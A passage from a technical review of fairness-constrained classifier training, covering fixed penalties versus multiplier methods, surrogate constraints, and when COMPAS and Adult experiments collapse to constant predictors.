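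Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this a general argument against fixed penalties in deep learning. Their smallest example minimises $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some limit $\epsilon$. The solution is where $\sin x$ equals $\epsilon$. Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty, so that the objective becomes $\cos x + c\sin x$, never gives this solution. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, as if there were no limit. If $c$ is above 1, it is at 0, where $\sin x$ is zero but $\cos x$ is at its maximum.

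Ramirez and colleagues found a similar jump in a small classification experiment, in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. The weight that came closest to the target gave 74% accuracy, whereas a method that adjusted the weight during training met the target with 84% accuracy. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

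The change is less abrupt when training can reach many classifiers between the two extremes. *Increasing Fairness in Predictions Using Bias Parity Score Based Loss Function Regularization*, a 2021 paper, raised the fairness penalty's weight step by step from zero until the prediction and fairness terms counted equally. Fairness improved immediately, while accuracy fell gradually.

The same paper tried raising the penalty to a power, which makes small gaps count for less. On the COMPAS figures, if the penalty is the sum of the squared gaps, the constant classifier scores better than the unconstrained one above a weight of about 1.1, better than the constrained one above about 10, and better than the adjusted one only above several hundred. Squaring therefore weakens the pressure to replace a nearly fair classifier with a constant one, but it also weakens the pressure to close the last of the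 gap. In the paper's experiments, higher powers needed larger weights, and the fourth power never reached the best level of fairness.

A penalty weight therefore means little without the penalty's formula. Even averaging the two COMPAS gaps instead of adding them would double every break-even weight in the table.

### Constraints and the multiplier method

The alternative is to state the largest acceptable gap, the tolerance $\epsilon$, and solve

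$$\text{minimise error} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{gap} \le \epsilon$$

The usual way to train under such a constraint is to turn it back into a penalty whose weight changes during training. This weight is the multiplier, $\lambda$. It normally starts at zero, and each round of the method has three steps:

1. Train the classifier to minimise $\text{error} + \lambda\,(\text{gap}-\epsilon)$, with $\lambda$ held fixed.
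2. Measure the new classifier's gap.
3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{gap}-\epsilon)\}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

The multiplier rises while the gap exceeds the tolerance and falls when the gap is below it. In practice, developers seldom train the model to completion in every round. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, replaced full training in each round with a single small update and still obtained classifiers that met their constraints. They also cover exact parity, where the gap must be zero. In that case, the multiplier rises when the signed gap is positive and falls when it is negative. Because the multiplier can become negative, it can penalize a gap in either direction.

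Suppose the method is applied to the four classifiers in the COMPAS table, with a tolerance of 0.10 for the total gap and a step size of 0.5. In the first round $\lambda$ is zero, so training picks the unconstrained classifier. Its gap of 0.48 is 0.38 above the tolerance, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.19. At that weight the adjusted classifier is best. Its gap of 0.02 is 0.08 below the tolerance, so $\lambda$ falls to 0.15. From then on $\lambda$ stays close to 0.13, and training alternates between the adjusted and constrained classifiers, never picking the constant one.

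Suppose that training can reach only the unconstrained classifier and the constant. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises to 0.19 and then to 0.38, which is above the break-even weight of 0.29, so training switches to the constant. The gap is now zero, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.05 a round until it is below 0.29 and the unconstrained classifier returns for one round. This cycle repeats indefinitely. To bring the average gap to 0.10, training must use the unconstrained classifier in about 21% of rounds and the constant in the rest. A developer who stops at an arbitrary round and keeps the latest classifier will therefore get the constant about four times in five.

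Barthakur and Chamon warn that the last round is not necessarily the best. One remedy is to keep the classifiers from every round and pick one at random for each prediction. In the example, this meets the tolerance on average with an error rate of 44%, three points lower than the constant classifier's. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) uses a method of this kind. It treats training as a game between a learner, which fits a classifier, and an auditor, which sets a multiplier for each constraint and puts the largest multipliers on the most violated constraints. The result is a weighted mixture of the learner's classifiers.

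Their method also caps the sum of the multipliers for numerical stability. If the cap is lower than the break-even weight, it also prevents the constant classifier from being chosen, but the classifier chosen instead may exceed the fairness tolerance.

Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that never stops growing often means no classifier can satisfy the constraint, so unending growth is a useful warning. Under equalized odds, that warning is largely lost, because almost any model can satisfy the constraint by predicting the same class for everyone. Once training collapses to that solution, the multiplier stops growing.

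The usual argument for putting constraints first has a similar problem, because a constant classifier meets the fairness requirement but has no practical use. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument, reasonably claiming that a classifier meant to be fair serves no practical purpose if it breaks the requirement, however accurate it is.

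### What a tolerance changes

Of the four COMPAS classifiers, only the constant has no gap, so a developer who required exact parity and could choose only from the table would have to choose it. If the developer allowed a total gap of up to 0.05, the adjusted classifier would also qualify, and because it is more accurate, the constant could not be the solution, however strictly the developer enforced the limit. A fixed penalty, however, still applies to the adjusted classifier's remaining gap of 0.02. If the penalty's weight is high enough, the constant scores better overall despite being 11.5 points less accurate.

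However, a tolerance as small as 0.05 doesn't help a developer whose training can reach only the unconstrained classifier, because that classifier's gap is 0.48.

Requiring exact parity doesn't have to make a classifier predict one class for everyone if training can reach better classifiers. Barthakur and Chamon trained on COMPAS with demographic parity as an exact requirement, and the overall share of people labelled positive stayed close to that of the unconstrained model. A tolerance of 0.0001 gave almost the same result, while a tolerance of 0.01 left visibly larger differences between groups. Based on these results, they argue against using tolerances because it is hard to know in advance how a given value will change the solution.

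They did get nearly constant classifiers when they set the positive rate itself, requiring the model to label 10% or 90% of every group positive. Those targets require the same prediction for 90% of people, so most of the collapse was built into the specification. A target of 50% gave the same test accuracy as ordinary demographic parity.

The classifier's final gap may also differ from the tolerance the developer requested, because training usually replaces the exact constraint with a smooth surrogate. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) found that results almost met the requested tolerance with one surrogate but missed it by a wide margin with another.

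### Rare positives make collapse cheap

When few people are positive, predicting "negative" for everyone is nearly always right, so a classifier that collapses to this prediction loses little accuracy. The penalty doesn't shrink along with the base rate $p$, because neither error rate depends on $p$.

The accuracy lost by switching from a classifier to the all-negative constant is

$$e_0 - e = p\cdot TPR - (1-p)\cdot FPR$$

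Take a classifier that finds 60% of positive people, wrongly flags 5% of negative people and has a total parity gap of 0.10:

| Base rate | Classifier's error | Constant's error | Constant wins above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.5% | 50% | $w = 2.75$ |
| 20% | 12% | 20% | $w = 0.80$ |
| 10% | 8.5% | 10% | $w = 0.15$ |
| 5% | 6.75% | 5% | any weight, even zero |

A weight of 0.5 would be harmless in the first two rows and cause a collapse in the third. A real classifier would predict positive less readily as positives grew rarer, so its advantage would shrink more slowly than it does here. But the constant classifier is wrong only about the positive people, so no classifier can beat its accuracy by more than $p$, and the break-even weight can't exceed $p/g$.

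The two data sets that recur most often in this research are COMPAS and Adult, a set of census records used to predict high incomes. Collapsing to one class is harder on COMPAS. In the versions that Boubekraoui and colleagues used, the rarer class makes up 45.5% of COMPAS but only 24.2% of Adult, so predicting the more common class for everyone lowers accuracy on Adult by at most 24 points.

Correcting ProPublica's recidivism rate also lowers the break-even penalty weight for COMPAS's own labels, which have a total error-rate gap of about 0.42. The weight falls from roughly 0.25 to roughly 0.05 because the correction shrinks the labels' accuracy lead over the constant classifier.

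Experiments with the fairness method AdaFair fit this pattern. *AdaFair* (2019) compared it with other such methods on four data sets. Where one class was much rarer, AdaFair reached parity with far higher TPRs than the other methods. On COMPAS, where the classes are nearly balanced, it achieved about the same parity as they did. AdaFair's advantage depended on minimising balanced error, the average of the FPR and the FNR. A classifier that predicts one class for everyone has a balanced error of 50%, however rare the positives are. When AdaFair minimised ordinary error instead, it still achieved parity, but with low TPRs.

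Rare positives also make equality easier to reach by chance. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, listed all 553 million ways that a classifier's results could turn out for 56 people in two groups. The share of outcomes with perfect equal opportunity grew as positives became rarer. If each group has only one positive person, each group's TPR must be 0 or 1, and the two match in half of the cases. The method counts every outcome equally, although a real classifier's outcomes aren't equally likely, and the small sample exaggerates the effect.

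In small batches, sampling noise favours a constant classifier. Suppose a useful classifier has a true TPR of 50% in each group, and a training batch contains five positive people from each. Its measured TPRs will differ by about 25 points on average, by chance alone. A constant classifier's measured gap is zero in every batch, so a penalty on the measured gap falls only on the useful classifier, even though its true TPRs are equal.

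### Penalties on predicted probabilities

Many methods calculate the penalty from predicted probabilities instead of final yes-or-no labels, because a small change to the model shifts the probabilities slightly but leaves most labels the same. Training can then reduce the penalty in small steps, which can lead to parity but also to a model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

Suppose a model's average predicted chance of reoffending is 52% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and the penalty is the 13-point difference. If training moves every prediction towards the overall base rate of 47%, leaving it at a fraction $s$ of its original distance from that rate, the difference between the groups is also multiplied by $s$. It falls to 6.5 points at $s=0.5$ and 0.65 points at $s=0.05$.

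The labels change too. With a cutoff of 50%, the model labels someone positive only if their original probability was above

$$0.47 + \frac{0.03}{s}$$

That is 53% at $s=0.5$ and 77% at $s=0.1$. At $s=0.05$ it is 107%, which nobody can reach, so the model predicts that nobody will reoffend. Penalties for equalized odds can shrink in the same way, since they compare average predictions separately among people who did and did not reoffend. But the model fits the data less well as its outputs converge, which raises the prediction error. The penalty weight determines whether the smaller penalty outweighs this increase.

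Some penalties on probabilities don't reward pulling all the predictions towards one value. A correlation coefficient, for example, divides by the spread of the predictions, so shrinking them all towards one value by the same factor leaves it unchanged. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) uses a correlation-based penalty but still describes the usual trade-off, in which a larger penalty weight brings the groups' predictions closer together and raises the classification error.

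### Choosing the trade-off after training

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) write in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* that there is no standard, widely accepted method for training neural networks under constraints. To find a suitable penalty weight, developers generally have to retrain the model for each value they try.

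Some recent work avoids the repeated training by leaving the choice until afterwards. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, build on a known result about demographic parity. If a developer knew each person's true probability of being positive, the most accurate classifier within a given tolerance would use a separate cutoff for each group:

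$$\frac12 + \frac{t}{2p_1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac12 - \frac{t}{2p_0}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the two groups' shares of the population, and $t$ is the smallest shift that brings the gap within the tolerance. With the group sizes in Zafar and colleagues' data, a shift of 0.05 would raise the cutoff for Black defendants to about 54% and lower it for white defendants to about 44%. Changing the tolerance requires only a quick search for a new $t$.

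Adjusting cutoffs after training can reduce accuracy. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train the model to place people whose labels might have to change close to the cutoff for exact parity, so that relaxing the tolerance recovers more accuracy. They tested one trained model at ten settings on each of four data sets, including COMPAS and Adult, and it generally gave better trade-offs than two other methods that allow adjustment after training. On COMPAS, a method that needs retraining for each setting did better on one overall measure but also produced more poor results at some settings.

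A developer with such a model can see the accuracy at every tolerance before choosing one, and would notice if accuracy fell to the trivial level. The method does not yet cover equalized odds, which Sakata and Fukuchi leave to future work.

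## When the training formula differs from the true error rates

The break-even weights for COMPAS assume that training uses the true gap between two groups' error rates. Most training methods can't use that gap, so developers replace it with a smoother formula, the surrogate constraint. If the surrogate differs enough from the true gap, training can satisfy the surrogate while the error rates stay far apart.

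### Why error rates need a substitute

Most classifiers give each person a score $t$ and predict the positive class if $t$ is above zero. Training calculates the gradient, which is how fast the objective changes with each of the classifier's weights, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the objective.

An error rate gives no direction for adjusting the weights, because it is one count divided by another. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves every prediction the same, so the rate's slope is zero. When someone's score does cross the cutoff, the rate jumps and has no slope at that point.

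For a group with $n$ truly negative people, a surrogate replaces the all-or-nothing step with a smooth function $\phi$:

$$FPR=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[t_i>0]\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(t_i)$$

The simplest choice is $\phi(t)=t$, which turns the error rate into an average score. Another is the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Accuracy is also a count, and logistic regression likewise minimises a smooth loss instead of the number of mistakes. Some researchers optimise the counts directly with mixed-integer programming, but Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, note that this takes too much computation on large data sets.

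### The covariance constraint

Zafar and colleagues used a surrogate based on covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. One quantity is the person's group, and the other is how far the classifier's mistakes lie from its decision boundary. For false positives, the constraint is

$$-c\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)\,g_i\;\le\;c,\qquad g_i=\min\!\left(0,\ \frac{1-y_i}{2}\,y_i\,d_i\right)$$

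- $d_i$ is person $i$'s signed distance from the boundary. It is positive if the classifier predicts that the person will reoffend. In logistic regression it is simply the score.
- $y_i$ is 1 for people who reoffended and $-1$ for those who did not. The fraction $(1-y_i)/2$ is therefore 0 for reoffenders, which removes them from the sum, and 1 for everyone else.
- The minimum keeps only mistakes. For a false positive, $g_i$ is $-d_i$, and for everybody else it is 0.
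- $z_i$ is 0 for Black defendants and 1 for white defendants, and $\bar z$ is the white share of the data, about 0.40. The bracket is therefore $-0.40$ for Black defendants and $0.60$ for white defendants, so mistakes in the two groups pull the sum in opposite directions.
- $c$ is the largest covariance that the developer allows, and $N$ is the number of people.

A Black defendant wrongly given a score of 2 adds 0.8 to the sum, and a white defendant with the same wrong score subtracts 1.2. The version for false negatives replaces $(1-y_i)/2$ with $(1+y_i)/2$, which removes the people who did not reoffend from the sum.

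Some rearranging shows what the formula actually balances. Let $m$ be the average score of a group's false positives. With the group sizes in these data, the covariance equals

$$0.24\,\big[(1-p_B)\,FPR_B\,m_B-(1-p_W)\,FPR_W\,m_W\big]$$

The formula contains two factors besides the FPRs. The factor $m$ measures how badly wrong the mistakes are, and $1-p$ appears because the sum runs over everyone, not just people who did not reoffend. Zafar and colleagues write that a boundary with equal error rates will have a covariance close to zero, but this is true only if these two factors roughly match across groups.

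On COMPAS, $1-p$ is 0.48 for Black defendants and 0.61 for white defendants. If the average wrong score is the same in both groups and the covariance is exactly zero, an FPR of 20% for white defendants corresponds to one of about 26% for Black defendants. The false negative version leaves white defendants with the higher FNR.

Both gaps that remained in the COMPAS experiment, 3 points in FPR and 11 in FNR, have these directions. Zafar and colleagues attribute them to the small training set of 2,639 people, which makes the covariance hard to estimate. The base rates may also have contributed, but the original gaps had the same directions, so any incomplete correction would leave similar gaps.

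The tolerance $c$ is also hard to interpret. Zafar and colleagues set it as a fraction of the unconstrained classifier's covariance, and the formula gives no way to convert that fraction into percentage points of FPR.

### Constraints that miss the true gap

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) examined several surrogates of this kind in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* and found that a classifier can satisfy them perfectly and still be very unfair. They worked mainly with demographic parity, but most of their analysis also applies to equal opportunity if the formulas include only people whose true label is positive.

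They first criticize the linear surrogate, $\phi(t)=t$, which compares the groups' average scores. It is popular because it is convex, which roughly means that training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. But the classifier's intercept, the fixed number added to every score, doesn't affect it. Adding 2 to everyone's score raises both averages by 2, so the difference between them stays the same even though many people may cross the cutoff.

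Suppose four people in Group A have scores of $-3$, 1, 1 and 1, and four in Group B have $-1$, $-1$, $-1$ and 3. Each group's average score is zero.

| Added to every score | Group A labelled positive | Group B labelled positive | True gap | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 50 points | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 100% | 25 points | 0 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The surrogate is satisfied in every row, including the last, where the classifier predicts the same class for everyone. Moving the intercept that far therefore doesn't reduce a penalty on the surrogate. Training can still produce a constant classifier by shrinking the weights on people's features, which does bring the average scores together.

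Donini and colleagues proposed a similar linear constraint in 2018 and gave a condition under which it stays close to the true gap. Lohaus and colleagues object that a developer can check this condition only after training, when calculating the true gap is just as easy.

A method published by Wu, Zhang and Wu in 2019 bounds the true gap with two formulas, one always above it and one always below. The upper formula replaces the step function with $\max(0,1+t)$ and the lower one with $\min(1,t)$. If everyone has a score of zero, the true gap is zero, but the upper formula gives 1 and the lower one $-1$. Reducing the upper value requires lower scores in Group A and higher scores in Group B, while increasing the lower value requires the reverse. Tight limits on both values can therefore rule out every classifier.

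On a synthetic data set, Lohaus and colleagues found no solution when the allowed gap was 1.13 in either direction. The true gap is a difference between two shares, so it can't exceed 1, and every classifier already satisfies any limit on it loose enough for the training problem to have a solution.

### Moving a few scores

A flexible model can also get around the linear surrogate by greatly changing a few people's scores, which shifts a group's average without changing anybody's label.

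Suppose two groups each have 100 truly negative people. In Group A, 60 have a score of 1 and are false positives, while 40 have a score of $-1$. In Group B, 30 have a score of 1 and 70 have a score of $-1$. The model then lowers the scores of three people in Group A from $-1$ to $-21$.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score before | 0.2 | $-0.4$ | 0.6 |
| Average score after | $-0.4$ | $-0.4$ | 0 |
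| FPR before and after | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

The surrogate now shows perfect parity, but Group A's FPR is still twice Group B's, and accuracy hasn't changed. The logistic loss has fallen slightly because the model was already right about those three people and is now more confident. Neither part of the objective therefore penalizes the change.

The covariance formula of Zafar and colleagues prevents this move because it counts only mistakes, but it allows a similar one. If the groups have equal sizes and base rates, lowering the scores of Group A's 60 false positives from 1 to 0.5 brings the covariance to zero, even though all 60 remain false positives.

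Lohaus and colleagues saw the pattern in models trained on 1,000 people from the Adult income data. Tightening the linear constraint had no effect on the true gap when they allowed the model to be complex. It reduced the gap only when they forced the model to be simpler.

Extreme scores are common enough to matter even when nothing is designed to produce them. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that 7.6% of people in Adult and 5.1% in COMPAS had scores unusually far from the boundary, nearly all on the positive side. A linear surrogate gives these people far more influence than everyone else, although each counts only once in the true rate.

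### Tighter surrogates

Yao and colleagues recommend a surrogate that stays between 0 and 1, so that no single person can outweigh many others. In the example with three altered scores, the alteration lowers the gap measured with a sigmoid only from 0.14 to 0.13. Both values still understate the true gap of 0.30. Multiplying every score by 10 before applying the sigmoid brings the measured gap to 0.30, both before and after the alteration.

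At a score of 1, the ordinary sigmoid has a slope of about 0.2, but the steeper one has a slope of about 0.0005, so it provides almost no gradient for anyone who isn't close to the cutoff. Yao and colleagues warn that too steep a curve makes training harder. On Adult, COMPAS and a set of bank marketing records, their moderately steep sigmoid gave smaller true gaps than the unbounded surrogates, at similar accuracy.

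*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* found that an ordinary sigmoid missed the requested limit by a wide margin, but multiplying the scores by 50 gave a close match. It reports no extra difficulty in training, perhaps because it used a more elaborate algorithm than plain gradient descent. These tests constrained the ratio between the groups' positive rates, which is related to demographic parity, so the result doesn't directly cover equalized odds.

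The same paper explains why boundedness helps. Suppose every sigmoid output is within $\gamma$ of 0 or 1, and the surrogate gap is at most $\epsilon$. The paper puts the true gap at no more than $\epsilon+\gamma$. That is slightly too low, because outputs of $1-\gamma$ throughout one group and $\gamma$ throughout the other give a surrogate gap of $1-2\gamma$ and a true gap of 1. A safe limit is

$$\text{true gap}\le\frac{\epsilon+\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

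With $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.02$, this is about 0.07. The linear surrogate has no comparable limit, because its scores can be any size.

Song and colleagues ask when minimising a surrogate objective leads to the same decisions as minimising the true one. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, they give conditions that a developer can check from the slopes of the loss functions at a score of zero. Logistic regression with a linear covariance penalty meets these conditions only if the penalty weight $w$ is low enough.

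The reason for the limit is closely related to the three altered scores. Consider people with the same features, who are truly positive with probability $q$ and belong to Group A with probability $a$, where Group A is a share $\pi$ of the population. Their score contributes

$$\log(1+e^t)-St,\qquad S=q-w(a-\pi)$$

to the objective. If $S$ is between 0 and 1, there is a best score. Otherwise, the objective keeps falling as the score becomes more extreme. With $q=0.1$, $a=0.9$ and $\pi=0.5$, $S$ turns negative once $w$ passes 0.25, and training can then lower the objective forever by pushing these people's scores towards minus infinity.

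In a simulation, Song and colleagues calculated a maximum safe weight of 1.18, above which the results moved steeply away from the true optimum. They had to confine the simulated features to a fixed range, because otherwise the maximum safe weight would have been zero. Their theory also assumes the classifier can be any function of the features, whereas a real model can represent only some functions.

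Another approach compares the groups' whole distributions of predictions, which differ in the three-score example even though the averages match. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, penalise the difference between distributions and report smaller gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity on four tabular data sets and one image set. This penalty still allows a collapse, because a model that gives everybody the same probability has identical distributions in both groups.

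### A useless classifier or an unfair one

A surrogate failure is nearly the opposite of a collapse, in which the error rates are equal but the classifier is useless. In a surrogate failure, the classifier stays accurate and satisfies the training formula for parity while its true error rates stay unequal, which makes the failure another candidate for reward hacking. Developers can detect a collapse from its poor accuracy, but they can discover a surrogate failure only by counting the actual errors in each group.

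Replacing a loose surrogate with a tight one can close the true gap but push the classifier toward predicting one class for everyone. Lohaus and colleagues designed a method that adjusts the penalty until the true gap closes. On the Adult data, it produced a nearly constant classifier, as did the other methods that achieved parity.

*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* contains a similar result. On the Adult dataset, its classifiers were 81% accurate under one ratio constraint and 85% accurate under another. With both constraints together, accuracy fell to 75.7%, about what a classifier would get by predicting a low income for everyone. Accuracy alone doesn't prove that the classifier made the same prediction for everyone, but it was essentially no more accurate than one that did. The tight surrogate worked as intended, since the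 true rates met both constraints.

### Equal in training, unequal in testing

Even an exact formula measures the gap in error rates only for the people in the training data. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues raised this problem for large networks, which can fit their training examples almost perfectly. They trained a network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays and tried to make it work equally well for men and women.

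They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. The table shows the average difference in AUC between men and women. The equal-loss penalty acts on the difference between the groups' average prediction losses.

| Training method | Training set | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
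| No fairness penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equalized odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |

The error-rate gaps were tiny in training and much larger in testing. With two of the three penalties, the network ended with a larger test gap than it did with no penalty. The network without a penalty also had almost no gap on its training data, so the penalties had little to correct.

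The test results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test set had only 234 images and a few patients could change the AUC for one sex considerably. On the validation set, which had about 45,000 images that the network had not trained on, the gaps stayed at about 0.01 or less. The experiment shows convincingly that a small training gap is little evidence of fairness on other data, but not that the penalties made matters worse.

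Cherepanova and colleagues also applied the penalties to the validation set. The gaps on that set became slightly larger than with no penalty, and they concluded the penalties were bad proxies for a difference in AUC.

The equal-loss penalty was the one apparent success. For consolidation, a condition in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it cut the test gap between men and women from 0.088 to 0.016, but it also widened the differences between age groups. Cherepanova and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, in which a flexible model changes its decision boundary to satisfy a constraint on one characteristic and becomes less fair to groups that the constraint doesn't cover.

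Their equalized odds penalty has the same base-rate problem as the covariance formula, because it divides each group's false positives by the size of the whole group. With COMPAS base rates, a classifier with truly equal error rates would still be penalized. The penalty would be 13 points for a constant classifier, the full difference in base rates, and smaller for a useful classifier with equal rates. The mistake therefore gives some accidental protection against collapse, but it also pushes training away from true parity.

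In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) used the same formula but largely avoided the problem. They trained a network normally to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, then retrained only its last layer with a fairness penalty, on data with equal numbers of men and women of each hair colour. Balanced data make the base rates equal, so the formula's error disappears, and a single layer has much less capacity to memorise examples. The difference between training and test fairness shrank, though accuracy fell somewhat.

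Later work suggests the problem also occurs outside large image networks. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) trained several fairness methods on COMPAS, with sex as the protected characteristic, and all of them were less fair on new people than on the training data. The difference was largest when there was little data.

A change of population can do more damage. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trained classifiers on data from California and tested them on other states. In those states, classifiers trained with one common kind of fairness constraint were less fair than a classifier with no constraint.

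## What experiments on COMPAS and other data found

Whether an accuracy of 60% suggests collapse depends on the data. The best constant classifier is right for 53% of people in one version of the COMPAS data and for about 76% in the Adult income data. A more useful figure is a classifier's lead, which is how many percentage points more accurate it is than the best constant classifier on the same data.

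The lead also limits how uniform the predictions can be. Changing one person's label from "won't reoffend" to "will reoffend" corrects at most one mistake, so a classifier with a 10-point lead over predicting "nobody reoffends" must label at least 10% of people "will reoffend". But a classifier can give varied predictions and still have no lead if enough of them are wrong.

### The best-known COMPAS experiment

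Zafar and colleagues trained a logistic regression on half of the defendants and tested it on the rest, using five facts about each: age band, sex, race, number of prior offences, and whether the charge was a felony. Without constraints, its accuracy was 66.8%, about 14 points higher than predicting the more common outcome for everyone. The false positive rate was 35% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants, and the false negative rate was 31% for Black defendants and 61% for white defendants.

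They then tried to close these gaps with their covariance constraint, heavier penalties on one group's mistakes, and Hardt and colleagues' method of adjusting a trained classifier. The table shows each method's accuracy when the aim was to equalise the FPR, the FNR or both.

| Method | FPR only | FNR only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance constraint | 66.0% | 66.2% | 66.1% |
| Heavier penalties on one group's mistakes | 64.3% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
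| Adjustment after training | 65.9% | 65.3% | 64.5% |

All nine figures are at least 11 points above 53%, the accuracy of predicting the more common class for everyone. The lowest figure in the last column, 64.5%, comes from adjusting a classifier after training, so it is not evidence about constrained training. The two methods that changed the training lost less than one point of accuracy.

The predictions can't have been close to constant either. The classifier trained under both covariance constraints had a lead of 13 points, so it must have labelled at least 13% of defendants positive. If about two-thirds of its positive labels were correct, as with the unconstrained classifier, it labelled about 40% of defendants positive.

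The adjusted classifier nearly closed the error-rate gaps and still kept a lead of more than 11 points, so near-parity on these data doesn't require a useless classifier.

COMPAS is also a fairly easy case for equalized odds, because the same change shrinks both error-rate gaps. Black defendants have the higher FPR and the lower FNR, which means the classifier predicts reoffending more readily for them than for white defendants. Predicting it less readily for Black defendants lowers their FPR and raises their FNR. When Zafar and colleagues constrained only the FPR, the FNR gap also fell, from 30 points to 14.

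Their synthetic data include a harder case, in which one group has both the higher FPR and the higher FNR. Closing the FNR gap alone widened the FPR gap from 25 points to 55. Closing both gaps reduced accuracy from 80% to 69% when the classifier couldn't use group membership. That loss was many times larger than on COMPAS, though the classifier kept nearly two-thirds of its lead over a constant prediction, which would have scored 50%. The mild COMPAS result is therefore weak evidence about data where one group is harder to predict.

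### A much larger loss on COMPAS

Another set of COMPAS results looks more like a collapse. In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) assume that the recorded outcomes are biased. Their method gives some training examples more weight than others, measures how far the classifier is from parity, then adjusts the weights and retrains, repeating this 100 times.

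They compared this reweighting with an unconstrained logistic regression, separate cutoffs for each group, and a multiplier method they call the Lagrangian approach. The surrogate in the multiplier method was a hinge function, which grows steadily as a score moves further to the wrong side.

The COMPAS data cover 7,918 people and four overlapping groups: Black, white, male and female defendants. The constraints compare each group's rate with the rate for everybody. Each cell in the table gives the error rate on test data, followed by the parity violation in percentage points.

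| Parity rule | Unconstrained | Separate cutoffs | Multiplier method | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 31.5%, 24 | not tested | 42.7%, 6 | 35.1%, 7 |
| Equal opportunity | 31.5%, 24 | 31.6%, 3 | 36.9%, 11 | 33.6%, 8 |
| Demographic parity | 31.5%, 20 | 32.5%, 2 | 40.2%, 5 | 35.4%, 2 |
| Demographic parity, groups hidden from the classifier | 31.2%, 14 | not tested | 40.4%, 5 | 42.6%, 3 |

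The multiplier method raised the error rate from 31.5% to 42.7% under equalized odds. Jiang and Nachum do not report the base rate, so the exact gap between this and a constant classifier is unknown. In the other versions of COMPAS described so far, the rarer class makes up 44% to 47% of people, so always predicting the more common class gives an error rate of 44% to 47%. If the same is true here, the constrained classifier's error rate was only about 2 to 4 points lower than that, compared with 13 to 16 points lower for the unconstrained one. If only 43% of these 7,918 people reoffended, the constrained classifier was almost no more accurate than predicting that nobody would.

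But the classifier was not constant, because its parity violation was nearly 6 points and a constant classifier would have none. It could still have given almost everyone the same label. For example, a classifier that finds 10% of all reoffenders but only 4% of those in one group would have a violation of about that size.

Equalized odds can't explain most of the lost accuracy, because reweighting achieved almost the same parity on the same data with an error rate of 35.1%. The comparison is even clearer for equal opportunity, where separate cutoffs raised the error rate by only 0.1 points and left a smaller violation than either training method. The multiplier method had a higher error rate and a larger violation, so its training had missed a fairer and more accurate classifier.

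Reweighting also had a high error rate under demographic parity when the classifier did not have access to defendants' group membership. The rate was 42.6%, almost the same as the multiplier method's worst figure. Without group membership, a classifier can only correct for group differences through other features that also help predict reoffending.

Jiang and Nachum write in an appendix that without slack, meaning a tolerance on the constraints, the multiplier method "often converged to degenerate solutions". They therefore increased the tolerance in steps of 5% and kept the first solution that was not degenerate. The 42.7% comes from a run that passed this filter, and the table leaves out any worse runs at tighter tolerances.

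"Degenerate" most naturally means predicting the same class for everyone, or nearly everyone. But Jiang and Nachum don't define the word, count the failures or name the data sets on which they occurred. Their remark is good evidence that this kind of training often fails under strict constraints, but it doesn't establish that the training produced a constant classifier on COMPAS.

The multiplier method can also fail without predicting one class for everyone. On a set of German credit records, it raised the error rate under equalized odds from 25% to 34% and the violation from 11 points to 13, whereas a constant classifier would have had no violation.

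### "Mode collapse" in an adversarial network

*One-Network Adversarial Fairness*, by Adel, Valera and colleagues (2019), includes COMPAS experiments and uses the word "collapse" in a different sense. It describes a neural network that learns to predict an outcome while hiding a protected characteristic, which on COMPAS is race.

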